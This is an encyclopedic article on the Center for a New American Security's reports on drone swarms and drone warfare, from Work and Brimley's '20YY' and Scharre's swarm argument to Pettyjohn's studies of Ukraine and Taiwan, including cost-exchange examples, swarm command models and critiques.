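# The Center for a New American Security's reports on drone swarms and drone warfare

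## CNAS, its drone reports and the problem they address

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies US defence and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 45 to 50 full-time employees and had an operating budget of $13.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Its researchers have published reports on military drones since January 2014. A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard, usually an aircraft, that a remote operator or onboard software steers. The reports mostly examine whether large numbers of cheap drones can make up for a shortage of expensive ships and aircraft, and what happens when the enemy takes the same approach.

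Two people wrote most of the reports. One of them, Paul Scharre, is now CNAS's executive vice president and director of studies. He served in the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then went to the Pentagon. In *Robotics revolutionary*, an interview with the Army's acquisition magazine, Army AL&T, he recalled working there on ways to make a sluggish bureaucracy respond faster to troops in the field. Surveillance was a huge issue at the time, and drones were part of it. Scharre dislikes the usual military word "unmanned" because it suggests that no person is involved. He wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that he preferred "uninhabited vehicle", though he admitted to using "unmanned" himself.

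Stacie Pettyjohn, a political scientist, directs CNAS's Defense Program. Before joining CNAS, she spent more than a decade at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of military work, and co-led its wargaming centre from 2014 to 2020. She wrote the first of her four drone reports alone and the other three with Molly Campbell, a research assistant at CNAS. Hannah Dennis also co-wrote one of those three.

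The series began before Pettyjohn arrived, under Robert Work, CNAS's chief executive in 2013 and 2014. Work and Shawn Brimley, then the director of studies, published "20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age" in January 2014. Later that year Work became deputy secretary of defense, the second-highest post in the Pentagon. He held it until 2017 and, according to The Nation (2024), was a key figure in the department's drive to fund AI and robotics research.

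### Dearer weapons, smaller fleets

According to Scharre's *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force, which exclude war spending, rose by 22% and 27% after inflation from 2001 to 2008, while the number of ships in the US inventory fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%. These figures imply that the Navy ended the period with about 36% more money per ship and the Air Force with about 59% more per aircraft. The second figure is rough because the Navy flies aircraft too.

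Both sums include spending on wages, fuel and repairs, so neither is the price of a ship or a plane. Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, calculated that the cost of each active-duty service member grew by 57% in real terms between fiscal years 2001 and 2012. They warned that even if that growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel could take 46% of the defence budget by 2021, up from 34% in 2012. So some of the money that could have bought more ships and aircraft probably went to pay and benefits. The rest of the explanation is that each new generation of equipment costs more than the last. Work and Brimley's examples include the F-22 and F-35 fighters, which cost far more to buy than the non-stealthy aircraft they replace.

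Scharre thinks the process reinforces itself because, as numbers fall, the remaining ships and aircraft have to do more, which raises their cost and lowers their numbers again. Some thirty years earlier, the aerospace executive Norman Augustine had joked that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one tactical aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

A smaller fleet can still be a stronger one, as the American fleet was for about two decades after the Cold War. Work and Brimley spend much of their report explaining why. In the Second World War, half of the bombs from a typical American raid fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, so hitting a target took hundreds of aircraft. Guided weapons removed the need for this mass, the military term for strength that comes from numbers, because they correct their own course and are as accurate at long range as at short.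 An attacker has to fire only enough of them to get some past the defences, not enough to make up for inaccuracy. Guided munitions made up less than 10% of what US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A country with these weapons, and with the sensors and communications to aim them, could let its numbers fall without becoming weaker.

It could do this safely only while its enemies lacked the same weapons. By 2014 Chinese ballistic missiles could reach American bases throughout East Asia and aircraft carriers far into the western Pacific. Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Work and Brimley also pointed out that an irregular group could make a crude guided weapon by packing a small commercial drone with explosives. A force that relies on a few very expensive ships and aircraft is at a disadvantage against enemies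 who can hit what they find.

Defence gets costly as well. The standard measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. Work and Brimley gave the example of a defender who fires two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, to be sure of stopping a single ballistic missile. They called this a losing proposition over the long run and expected drone swarms to make it worse. The ratio leaves out the value of the target, and spending $30 million to save a warship is worthwhile. But the defender has a limited stock of interceptors and can run out even if each one is worth its price.

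### From "20YY" to the first robotics report

The "20YY" in the title comes from a series of war games that the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, ran between 1995 and 2000. The games were set in an unspecified year, "20XX", in which the United States faced a large rival with equally good guided weapons. Participants concluded that attackers would tend to beat defenders and that survival would depend on stealth, meaning any way of staying hidden. Work and Brimley use "20YY" for the period after 20XX, when drones and autonomous machines would be central to combat. Like the game designers, they left the year blank to avoid arguing about dates.

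Work and Brimley argue that battlefields become deadlier as guided weapons spread. At the same time, the rising cost of people and crewed vehicles shrinks the US force, perhaps below the size it needs to win, while commercial progress in computing, AI and miniaturisation makes drones more capable and cheaper. Once many countries have both guided weapons and cheap drones, they expect the size of a force to matter again, and because no country can afford a large crewed force, they expect large forces to be made up of drones. Much of this technology comes from companies that sell to consumers and businesses, so the United States could not expect to keep it to itself. Work and Brimley counted at least 75 countries already investing in drones.

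They were more careful than their title suggests about how big a change this would be. They wrote that these trends "may spark" a military-technical revolution, and "perhaps" a wider revolution in warfare. By a military-technical revolution they meant a dramatic gain in effectiveness from new technology together with new organisation and ways of fighting. They refused to use the better-known phrase "revolution in military affairs", which they associated with a 1990s belief that technology would lift the fog of war and make wars short and clean. Pettyjohn later took a position on the same question when she titled her report on Ukraine "Evolution Not Revolution".

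"20YY" now looks too hopeful about protecting drones from electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio links, navigation and sensors. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its operator, and usually on satellite navigation, and an enemy can attack both. Work and Brimley acknowledged this complaint but expected better-protected satellites, laser links and small, cheap receivers to ease much of the problem. Twelve years later, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, still assume extensive jamming of communications and GPS, and they want drones that can work despite it. Protected links may have helped large, costly drones, but the problem remains for the cheap drones that would be needed in large numbers.

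In *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, published the same week as "20YY", Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman (2014) found the report provocative. He thought it helped explain why a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce, since private industry was developing the underlying technology for other purposes. He wished it had more to say on policy, and noted that Work and Brimley dealt only very briefly with how drones might affect deterrence and stability in a crisis. This criticism is fair, as the report's main advice was to start thinking and experimenting early.

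CNAS gave the follow-up work to Scharre, as director of a new 20YY Warfare Initiative. *20YY* (Scharre and Brimley, 2014), an essay announcing the initiative, proposed bringing back mass with machines that were "cheap, expendable, and numerous". The military now calls such machines attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some. An attritable drone may return and fly again, but the plan doesn't depend on its return.

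Scharre's own first report, "Robotics on the Battlefield Part I: Range, Persistence and Daring", followed in May 2014. It covers what one machine can do by itself, and the subtitle lists the advantages. An uncrewed vehicle can go further and stay out longer because no one aboard gets tired. Scharre and Brimley had written of scouts that would watch an area for weeks or months. "Daring" refers to the commander's ability to send a machine on a mission too dangerous for people, such as going first to draw enemy fire. Scharre (2014) added that the winner of the robotics revolution would be whoever worked out how best to use the technology, not necessarily whoever had it first or had the best version.

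A long-range drone with good sensors can become as expensive and scarce as the aircraft it replaces, so such drones don't solve the problem of having too few aircraft. Scharre addressed that problem in Part II, "The Coming Swarm", in October 2014. He argued for building swarms, which are groups of drones that autonomously coordinate their behaviour with one another.

### The reports and their evidence

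In the nearly ten years between "The Coming Swarm" and Pettyjohn's first drone report, combatants used drones in large numbers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2024), a digest of the centre's research, mentions Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In 2014 Scharre had to argue from costs, history and imagined scenarios, but Pettyjohn could study actual wars. "Evolution Not Revolution" (February 2024) covers the fighting in Ukraine, and its companion, "Swarms over the Strait" (June 2024), examines what recent wars imply for a war over Taiwan. For the second report, the team built a dataset of international transfers of military drones, which runs from 1995 to September 2023, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2025).

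The next report, Pettyjohn and Campbell's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), examined whether US forces could protect themselves against drones. They organised the problem around the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. To stop a drone, defenders have to detect it, locate and track it, establish whose it is, choose a weapon, fire or jam, and then see whether they need to try again. They usually have minutes to do all of this, and a failure at any step can let the drone through. Part of the evidence comes from a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which experts played out Chinese drone attacks during a war over Taiwan. The 2026 report instead examines how Taiwan could use drones to defeat an invasion.

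| Date | Report | Authors | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2014 | 20YY | Work and Brimley | Will drones change how wars are fought? | History, budgets, technology trends |
| May 2014 | Robotics on the Battlefield, Part I | Scharre | What can single drones do better than crewed vehicles? | Argument about capabilities |
| Oct 2014 | Part II: The Coming Swarm | Scharre | What could cooperating drones add? | Costs, invented scenarios |
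| Feb 2024 | Evolution Not Revolution | Pettyjohn | Have drones revolutionised the war in Ukraine? | Observation of the war |
| June 2024 | Swarms over the Strait | Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell | How would drones affect a war over Taiwan? | Recent wars, transfer data |
| Sept 2025 | Countering the Swarm | Pettyjohn and Campbell | Can US forces defend themselves against drones? | Spending data, two case studies, tabletop exercise |
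| Feb 2026 | Hellscape for Taiwan | Pettyjohn and Campbell | Could Taiwan stop an invasion with drones? | Proposed battle plan, earlier studies, research trip |

After 2014, the reports' evidence gets closer to actual combat, though not steadily. The 2026 report is again largely a proposal about a war that has not happened, and it says its concept needs testing.

### Who pays for the work

CNAS takes money from companies, governments, foundations and individuals, and publishes its donors' names each year, grouped by the size of their gifts. For the year from October 2023 to September 2024, when both 2024 reports appeared, CNAS lists Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 bomber, at $500,000 or more. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and RTX each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, as did Neal Blue, through General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones. Two newer companies gave less. Anduril,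 which makes drones and counterdrone systems, gave $50,000 to $99,999, and Skydio, which makes small drones, gave $25,000 to $49,999.

CNAS's donor list also includes government bodies. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency gave $500,000 or more. The Office of Net Assessment, which ran the "20XX" games, and Taiwan's representative office in the United States each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. The Smith Richardson Foundation, a private funder of policy research, gave $500,000 or more. The list does not show which donors paid for which reports.

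On its page for prospective donors, CNAS promises "sole editorial direction and control" over its research. It accepts gifts on the condition, stated in a letter, that it keeps full control over any content they fund. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its authors speak for themselves. Companies that join its corporate partnership programme get access to its experts, invitations to events and the chance to take part in some research projects.

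Critics doubt that such rules are enough. Responsible Statecraft (2021), the magazine of a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, accused CNAS of advancing its donors' interests. Its main example was a CNAS paper that urged the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on more B-21 bombers without mentioning that Northrop Grumman was a large donor. This complaint concerns disclosure within the bomber paper, not the drone series.

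In the two most recent drone reports, Pettyjohn and Campbell do include a funding note and a link to the donor list. They credit general support to the Defense Program for both, and in 2025 they also thank a company called Obviant for paying for the budget analysis. A programme can spend general support as it likes, so readers can tell little from the note about whose money it was. Their advice also does not simply follow the donor list. In 2026 they advised Taiwan to buy large numbers of Taiwanese-made drones rather than fighter jets, which would not benefit Lockheed Martin or, presumably, an American drone company that wanted the order.

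## Scharre's 2014 case for robot swarms

When Scharre published *The Coming Swarm* in 2014, nobody had fought a battle with a robot swarm, so he could draw only on history, costs and a few early trials. In early 2015 he restated the argument in a six-part series of the same name for War on the Rocks.

The swarm projects Scharre described were modest, and none had yet faced enemy fire. In *Swarming the Battlefield*, a commentary for Defense News (2015), he described how one sailor had directed several uncrewed boats as they escorted a ship in a mock operation on the James River. The sailor told the group what to do, and the boats divided the work among themselves. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he added that Harvard researchers had built over a thousand simple robots that could arrange themselves into formations, and that the Naval Postgraduate School was working towards a dogfight between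 two swarms of 50 aircraft.

### The value of numbers

A force that spreads its weapons over many small vehicles gives the enemy more targets to shoot at and loses strength gradually. A navy with five ships loses a fifth of its firepower when one sinks, while the loss of one drone in 500 hardly matters. A large attack can also present more targets than a defence can handle. Scharre (2015) explained in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* that every defence has such a limit, because missile batteries run out of missiles, a gun can point in only one direction at a time, and even a laser usually needs several seconds on each target.

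In an invented example, a base can stop 20 drones, using one $1 million missile on each, and each drone costs the enemy $30,000. If the enemy sends 20 drones, it loses $600,000 worth of them and hits nothing. If it sends 30, it spends $900,000 and ten get through, while the defender has fired $20 million worth of missiles and must also repair the damage. Stopping the other ten would take another $10 million in missiles, plus the launchers and radars to use them. The enemy could offset that by sending ten more drones, for $300,000.

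Timing matters if the base can engage only 20 targets at once, because two waves of 15 would both fail. If the limit is the number of missiles in stock, two waves work as well as one. The calculation also omits how much damage ten small warheads can do, which might be a lot to parked aircraft but very little to a runway.

Scharre's best evidence that quality can't always make up for a lack of numbers is a simulation. In *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*, an article for The National Interest, he described a 2008 RAND study of an air war with China over Taiwan. The United States lost even though the analysts assumed that every missile from an American F-22 fighter hit and every Chinese missile fired at an F-22 missed. The F-22s ran out of missiles, and the surviving Chinese fighters went after the tankers and command aircraft. Even an excellent fleet can evidently be too small,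 but swarms are only one remedy. Another is to bring more missiles, which Scharre also recommended. In AFCEA's *Robotic Swarms Possess Paradigm-Shifting Potential*, an interview for a military electronics association, he urged the Navy to build a prototype robotic barge to launch them.

Scharre's main historical example is weaker. By 1944 the Allies were building over 167,000 aircraft a year and the Axis just under 68,000, and Germany's often superior aircraft could not make up the difference. But the Allies also had much larger economies, so the example doesn't show that a country can get more fighting power from the same money by buying many cheap machines, which is the harder claim Scharre needs.

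Scharre's case for swarms depends on the machines staying cheap. Designers can leave out much of the protection when nobody is aboard, but Scharre blames much of the high price of weapons on slow development. In the National Interest article he pointed out that a high-end car has about 100 million lines of code and an F-35 fighter 24 million, yet car prices have stayed roughly flat in real terms while aircraft prices have risen exponentially. Carmakers release new models every few years using proven technology, whereas most modern weapons take 20 to 30 years to develop, which gives officials time to add requirements. Drone programmes can be slow too, and a swarm that took the Pentagon 20 years to develop could easily be expensive.

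Scharre proposed a "high-low mix" in which cheap vehicles would supplement large, costly ones where possible. He expected that many jobs would still need the large ones.

### What coordination adds

Scharre wrote in the third article of the series that "a deluge is not a swarm," and he used an ant colony as his model of coordination. Each ant lays a chemical trail on its way home from food. Ants on the shortest route get back soonest, so the trail there becomes stronger and draws in more ants. The colony ends up using the shortest route, although no ant has compared the alternatives.

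Drones that coordinate like this could attack from several directions at once, or close gaps in a communications network after losing some of its relays. They could also spread over a wide area and combine their sensor readings to locate a target more accurately. In the 2014 report, Scharre compared them to a wolf pack that confronts its enemy with "an ever-shifting blur of threats" (quoted in Klare, 2024).

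The base example gives a rough idea of what coordination is worth. Suppose the 30 drones are assigned to ten targets before launch, three to each, and the defence stops 20 at random. The ten survivors hit about seven targets on average, because some were assigned to the same target. If they could divide the targets among themselves in flight, they would hit all ten. Without coordination, the enemy could send 40 drones, four to a target, and hit between nine and ten on average if the defence still stopped 20. In this example, coordination saves the enemy about ten drones, or $300,000, which is useful but hardly a new way of war. It should be worth much more against moving targets, because the drones first have to find them.

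Scharre argues for the larger claim with a theory of military history. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a RAND study by Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), distinguishes four ways of fighting. In a melee, everyone fights as an individual. In massed combat, soldiers fight in organised ranks, as in a Greek phalanx. In manoeuvre, separate formations move independently and support one another, for example by outflanking the enemy. In a swarm, many small, dispersed units strike together from all directions. Scharre presents these as a sequence in which each form is superior to the one before and needs better communications.

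Arquilla and Ronfeldt's own account is less tidy than Scharre's summary. They do expect information technology to bring swarming to the fore, but they write that all four forms have existed throughout history, and that mass and manoeuvre have each dominated at times over the past two centuries. They also describe swarms that lost. The British Army defeated the Zulus' swarming attacks in 1879 after one early reverse, and the Allies eventually beat the German submarine packs in the Atlantic. Information was crucial in the submarine campaign, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt say that swarming depends completely on robust, rapid communications. Scharre can therefore use this history more to show that swarms need good communications than to predict that they will succeed.

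Scharre writes that swarming requires a constant flow of information, a willingness to sacrifice individual units, and commanders who will give up control over details. People find all of this difficult, and he thinks robots suit it better. Robots are certainly easier to sacrifice, but it was unclear in 2015 whether their communications would survive a competent enemy.

### Commanding a swarm

In "Commanding the Swarm" Scharre set out four ways to organise the decisions.

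| Model | How it works | Communications | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Drones report to one planner, which gives each of them a task | High bandwidth, to and from the planner | Reaches a good plan quickly; most predictable | Fails if the enemy jams or destroys the planner; detailed plans can break down as conditions change |
| Hierarchical | "Squad" controllers direct small groups and take orders from higher controllers | High bandwidth, but a squad can react locally | Combines overall planning with quicker local decisions | Still relies on links between levels |
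| Consensus | Drones vote on a course of action or bid for tasks | Low bandwidth, between drones | No central planner to attack | Agreement takes time; jamming can prevent it |
| Emergent | Drones follow simple rules and react to what other drones do | No direct messages | Reacts fast; radio jamming between drones has no effect | Least predictable; may need many rounds to find the best solution |

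A central planner usually finds a good overall plan sooner, but drones that decide for themselves can respond faster to a sudden threat. Scharre thought the best swarm would switch between models, using bandwidth when it was available and relying on local decisions otherwise. In *Counter-Swarm*, Scharre (2015) suggested that emergent coordination could also be disrupted, since smoke or other interference could stop drones from observing one another and an enemy might feed them false signals. A West African frog similarly gives off a chemical that stops stinging ants from attacking it, then lives in their nest.

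Scharre wanted people to command the mission and leave the steering to the machines. A commander might draw up a detailed plan in advance, or set a task such as finding enemy targets and let the swarm work out how to do it. Several people could also split the job, with one monitoring the vehicles' condition, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force. He thought requiring human approval would also improve security. An intruder who broke into a fully autonomous swarm might turn it on its owners with a few lines of code, but if the use of force needed human authorisation, the intruder would have to fake that too.

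A person can approve a strike only over a working communications link, but emergent coordination is most attractive when jamming has cut the links. The commander must then choose between a swarm that stops attacking when jammed and one that attacks without permission. Scharre's recommendation to blend human and machine decisions is sensible but doesn't settle that choice. *The More than Human Biopolitics of Swarming*, a 2025 academic article on military robotics, examines the same tension between emergence and control.

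### Lanchester's square law

Later analysts have put the case for numbers into mathematics, using equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose side A has A units, each of which destroys enemy units at a rate a, and side B has B units with a rate b. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are:

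dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger value of unit quality times the square of its number of units wins. Doubling the quality of every unit doubles a force's strength, while doubling the number of units quadruples it.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 had roughly a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51. By the square law, three times as many P-51s would have been enough to overcome that advantage. Strictly, three to one gives a draw, because 9 × 1² equals 1 × 3², so the Americans would have needed slightly more. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (2026) reports that an article in the Chinese military's newspaper in March 2026 also used the square law to argue for large drone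 swarms.

The square law holds only if every unit can aim at any enemy and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last. Drone attacks often break these conditions. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that the equations describe continuous fire. A kamikaze drone attacks only once, because it destroys itself by crashing into its target. The salvo model of Wayne Hughes, an American naval tactician, fits it better, because it subtracts the number of weapons the defence can stop from the number fired. In the example of the base, going from ten drones to 20 gains the attacker nothing, and going from 20 to 40 gets 20 through. The square law also fails if the defender's weapons cover an area, because a denser swarm then exposes more drones to each shot.

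### Shmuel's objection

Shells that burst in the air are weapons of that kind, and the best-known criticism of Scharre's idea is based on them. Shmuel Shmuel, an analyst at the Israeli military's Dado Center, argued in *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival* (2018) that swarms look cheap only because modern air defences fire expensive missiles designed to catch jets. Shmuel noted that small drones are slow, fragile and low-flying, like the early aeroplanes that gunners learned to shoot down. Computers and modern radar would let gunners aim far better than they could in 1944.

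Shmuel estimated that a $3,000 shell from a 105 mm gun would destroy any drone within 50 metres of the burst. Military drones cost at least $28,000, so firing nine shells at one would still cost less than the drone. Making the drones faster, tougher or longer-ranged would raise their price and reduce their number. He conceded that guns would need missiles, jamming and many sensors alongside them.

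Scharre replied on Twitter two days later, in posts that the Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) reproduces. He agreed that guns could shoot down drones, but said the advantage of robots was that they didn't have to survive, so a military could build them cheaply and overwhelm the enemy with mass.

This doesn't answer the objection about cost. Losing drones is worthwhile only if they cost less than the defender spends stopping them plus the damage they do. Suppose the base in the example has guns that use five of Shmuel's shells on each drone. The base would spend $300,000 on ammunition to stop 20 drones, while the attacker would spend $900,000 on the whole attack. Scharre is right that ten would still get through, since guns can be saturated too. But the defender can buy more guns, and most of them, unlike the drones, will still be there for the next attack.

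Shmuel's own numbers are shaky. He based the 50-metre radius on the odds of shell fragments incapacitating people on the ground, which may not carry over to drones in the air. The drone price matters even more. In "Counter-Swarm" Scharre had noted that anyone could buy a GPS-programmable drone online for a few hundred dollars. A $3,000 shell has to bring down more than six $500 drones to cost less than what it destroys, which it could not do if the drones flew more than 100 metres apart. Drones this cheap can't carry much or fly far, however, so Scharre's argument looks strongest for attackers who can launch from nearby and weaker for a US force that has to cross an ocean.

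Scharre had anticipated much of this. "Counter-Swarm" listed machine guns as a potentially cost-effective defence, if radars could track small, slow, low-flying objects. It also covered high-powered microwaves, which might disable a whole swarm at once, but only at short range.

### What became of the recommendations

CNAS (2014) highlighted four recommendations when it released the report. It said the Pentagon should field swarms of autonomous boats to protect ships from fast attack craft, pay for several years of swarming experiments, investigate low-cost swarming aircraft, and test amphibious robots for reconnaissance and for clearing mines from beaches. Scharre told AFCEA that more unfunded plans would be pointless.

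The Pentagon funded swarm experiments years before it made a large effort to buy cheap drones, which came only with its Replicator programme in 2023. In 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones at once under a single operator. Scharre told the Senate in *Disruptive Change in Warfare* (2015) that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was trying to split the functions of one aircraft among a group of cheap, cooperating ones. A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, aimed to give small infantry units swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots for fighting in cities, according to Law in Action's *How to Swarm your Enemy*. In an October 2016 trial, three Navy fighters released 103 small, low-cost Perdix drones over California.

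The Navy demonstrated the boats before Scharre's report and tested them again in 2016, but there is little sign that it made them a regular escort for warships. There seems to be even less public record of the amphibious robots. It is hard to say how much of the research Scharre prompted, since some of it was under way before he wrote and his former CNAS colleague Robert Work was already at the Pentagon.

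Critics also question how many of these projects produced swarms. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that many formations the media call swarms do not qualify, because the machines in a swarm must respond to one another and to their surroundings. The drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics light show, for example, followed a program. Soon after Scharre's report, an Army officer told AFCEA that real applications were probably only a year or two away. Nearly ten years later, CNAS (2024) found that drones in Ukraine were working in stacks, with human operators flying them at different altitudes. Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, was still proposing that the US Army create its first units for swarm manoeuvre.

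## What the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East showed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let analysts observe two large armies using many cheap drones over a long period. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, compared how both sides used drones in each phase of the fighting up to September 2023. She drew on think-tank studies, news articles, and videos and photographs on social media. She also confidentially interviewed American and NATO officials and experts on the two militaries, but did no fieldwork in Ukraine.

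The videos need the most care because soldiers mostly post the strikes that hit. A hundred clips of burning vehicles might come from 150 attempts or 2,000, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Pettyjohn used them only to establish that a type of drone had attacked a certain kind of target or been used in a certain phase of the war. Some official counts also lack a reliable total for attempted strikes. By 30 August 2023 Ukraine had reported shooting down 1,570 Shaheds, the long-range Iranian kamikaze drones that Russia uses, but it had not consistently said how many Russia launched.

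### Types of drone

Pettyjohn sorts drones by whether their makers built them for civilian or military use, and by whether they are supposed to come back.

| | Reusable | Single-use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Camera quadcopters such as the DJI Mavic 3 | FPV drones carrying explosives |
| Military | Orlan-10 (scout), TB2 (armed) | Lancet-3 (short range), Shahed-136 (long range) |

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, fast racing drone that a pilot steers using the view from its camera. Commercial drones are cheap and easy to buy, but they carry little, don't fly far and are easy to jam. Military drones tend to have better sensors and more protection against jamming, but armies have fewer of them.

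The early success of the Turkish TB2 in Ukraine was misleading. Ukraine began the war with 24 of these large armed drones, which became famous through videos of them bombing Russian columns. At the time, Russian units were holding back their air-defence missiles for fear of hitting their own aircraft. In March 2022 the Russians began using the missiles properly and shot down most of the TB2s, and drones of that size largely disappeared from the front.

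### Stacks, spotters and replacements

The smaller drones that took over fly in stacks, at different altitudes so that they don't collide. At the top, a long-endurance drone with good sensors watches the area. When its crew sees a possible target, a second drone lower down gets the exact position. An operator passes this to an artillery battery or to the pilot of a kamikaze drone, and a drone then checks the damage. People do all the coordinating, sometimes over WhatsApp or Google Meet, so a stack is not a swarm in Scharre's sense, in which the machines coordinate themselves. Relying on people also limits how many drones can attack together.

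It was usually artillery that destroyed the target. Pettyjohn concluded that drones mattered more for finding targets than for striking them, because a common artillery shell carries more explosive than a small drone and guns can fire many shells quickly. Drones also saved scarce shells by helping gunners correct their aim. With Kropyva, a Ukrainian mapping app nicknamed "Uber for artillery", troops could attack as little as 30 seconds after receiving a target's coordinates. FPV drones had about six times the range of the most advanced antitank weapon, but they missed more often than they hit, and a hit was more likely to disable a tank than to destroy it.

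Both armies lost drones at a very high rate. Pettyjohn cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that Ukraine had lost about 90% of the drones it had used by the summer of 2022. Quadcopters lasted three flights on average, and military drones lasted six. A Mavic 3 quadcopter cost about $2,000, or less than $700 a flight. These figures come from a period of dense Russian jamming, before FPV drones became common, so they are weak evidence about losses today.

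Protecting commercial drones against jamming would have made them much more expensive, so both sides bought more of them instead, which Pettyjohn calls "resiliency through reconstitution". Ukrainian crews sometimes let an Orlan-10 fly past because their missile cost far more than the drone, which Russia would soon replace. This is good evidence for Scharre's claim that robots don't have to survive to be useful. But most of the evidence comes from drones launched close to the front, where his argument was already strongest.

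### The argument over a revolution

Pettyjohn's test is the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich's definition of a revolution in military affairs. By this definition, a revolution changes the character of war by making armed forces dramatically more effective, often by a factor of ten or more. To achieve this, they have to adopt new technology, connect it to their other systems, develop new ways of fighting and reorganise themselves. The result makes older weapons and methods obsolete.

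By September 2023 drones were widespread in the war in Ukraine, but it was doubtful that they had revolutionized warfare. Soldiers entered much of the data by hand, units often didn't share the information their drones collected, and artillery still dominated. Pettyjohn therefore called the war "at best, the early stages of a revolution". She added that drones might still bring about a real revolution as they became more autonomous and better connected.

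She points out that drones gave neither side a decisive edge, because each quickly copied the other. Ukraine began with three times as many small drones at the front as Russia and had lost that lead by early 2023. This part of her argument doesn't bear on whether drones have transformed war, because a weapon can do that without favouring either side. Machine guns changed how armies fought, though they gave nobody a quick victory in 1914.

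In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, argues that the war in Ukraine now meets the criteria for such a revolution. His test is whether established ways of fighting still produce the results commanders expect, and he thinks two of these methods no longer do.

Drones have made it harder to mass troops for an attack and to rely on air superiority. Drones find large formations and hit them before they reach the enemy, so Russia has mostly switched to assault groups of a handful of soldiers. Western armies expect their troops to move freely on the ground once their jets control the sky, but small drones flying a few hundred metres up can keep watching and attacking those troops no matter which side controls the air above.

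Ukraine has also made the kind of organisational change that Pettyjohn found lacking in 2023. Zagorodnyuk describes brigades that repair and modify their own drones and pass on what works, sometimes within days. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026, and it now has a separate Unmanned Systems Force.

Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. Per person, they cause 16 times as many casualties as the rest of the force, which looks like Krepinevich's factor of ten. But the comparison understates the contribution of the other 80%, who include the infantry holding the line and many people whose job isn't to inflict casualties.

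A second estimate suggests how fast drones overtook artillery. On ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, a speaker relayed the view of a brigade commander in the Ukraine war that artillery caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023 and that drones now caused 80%. These numbers are rough, and a shortage of artillery shells could also have raised the drones' share. If they are close to right, Pettyjohn's finding about artillery was correct for the months she studied but is now out of date.

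Her 2024 judgment that electronic warfare is the most effective way to stop drones also needs updating. Both armies now control some kamikaze drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, although the cables limit the drones' range and catch on trees. The effects of drones are also less local than they were. Zagorodnyuk describes Ukrainian drones that hit supply hubs and command posts 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, and Russia has launched almost 1,000 long-range drones in a single night.

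Other findings have held up better. Both sides still depend on replacing cheap drones in huge numbers, and Ukraine reportedly made 4 million in 2025. Concentrating troops is even harder than it was in 2023.

The distinction between stacks and swarms also still matters, though drones are becoming more autonomous. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk wrote that fully autonomous weapons were immature and often disappointing, and that people still supplied most of the intelligence. An American veteran in Ukraine's forces, who uses the call sign "Jackie", told Lawfare that some weapons there now guide themselves and pick their own targets. Both can be right, since a drone can find its own way to a target without coordinating with other drones. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, goes further, describing Ukrainian forces using air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming to retake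 territory. That is closer to what Scharre imagined than anything in the 2024 report, but it is unclear how much the drones coordinate among themselves and how much their operators direct them.

Pettyjohn's language has become stronger. In *Countering the Swarm* (2025), Pettyjohn and Campbell called drones "essential weapons on the front lines", though they still expected truly autonomous swarms to arrive only later. They did not return to the question of a revolution. In *Why the US Is Losing the Drone War* (2026), the programme The Indicator used its own phrase, "revolution in cheap drones", to promote an interview with Pettyjohn.

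Judging by the evidence from 2026, "evolution" is too weak a word for the change in Ukraine. Armies with strong air forces might not have the same experience. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked aircraft and infantry, and the speaker on ChinaTalk thought artillery might cause the most deaths in a NATO war, at least at first.

### Attacks on American forces

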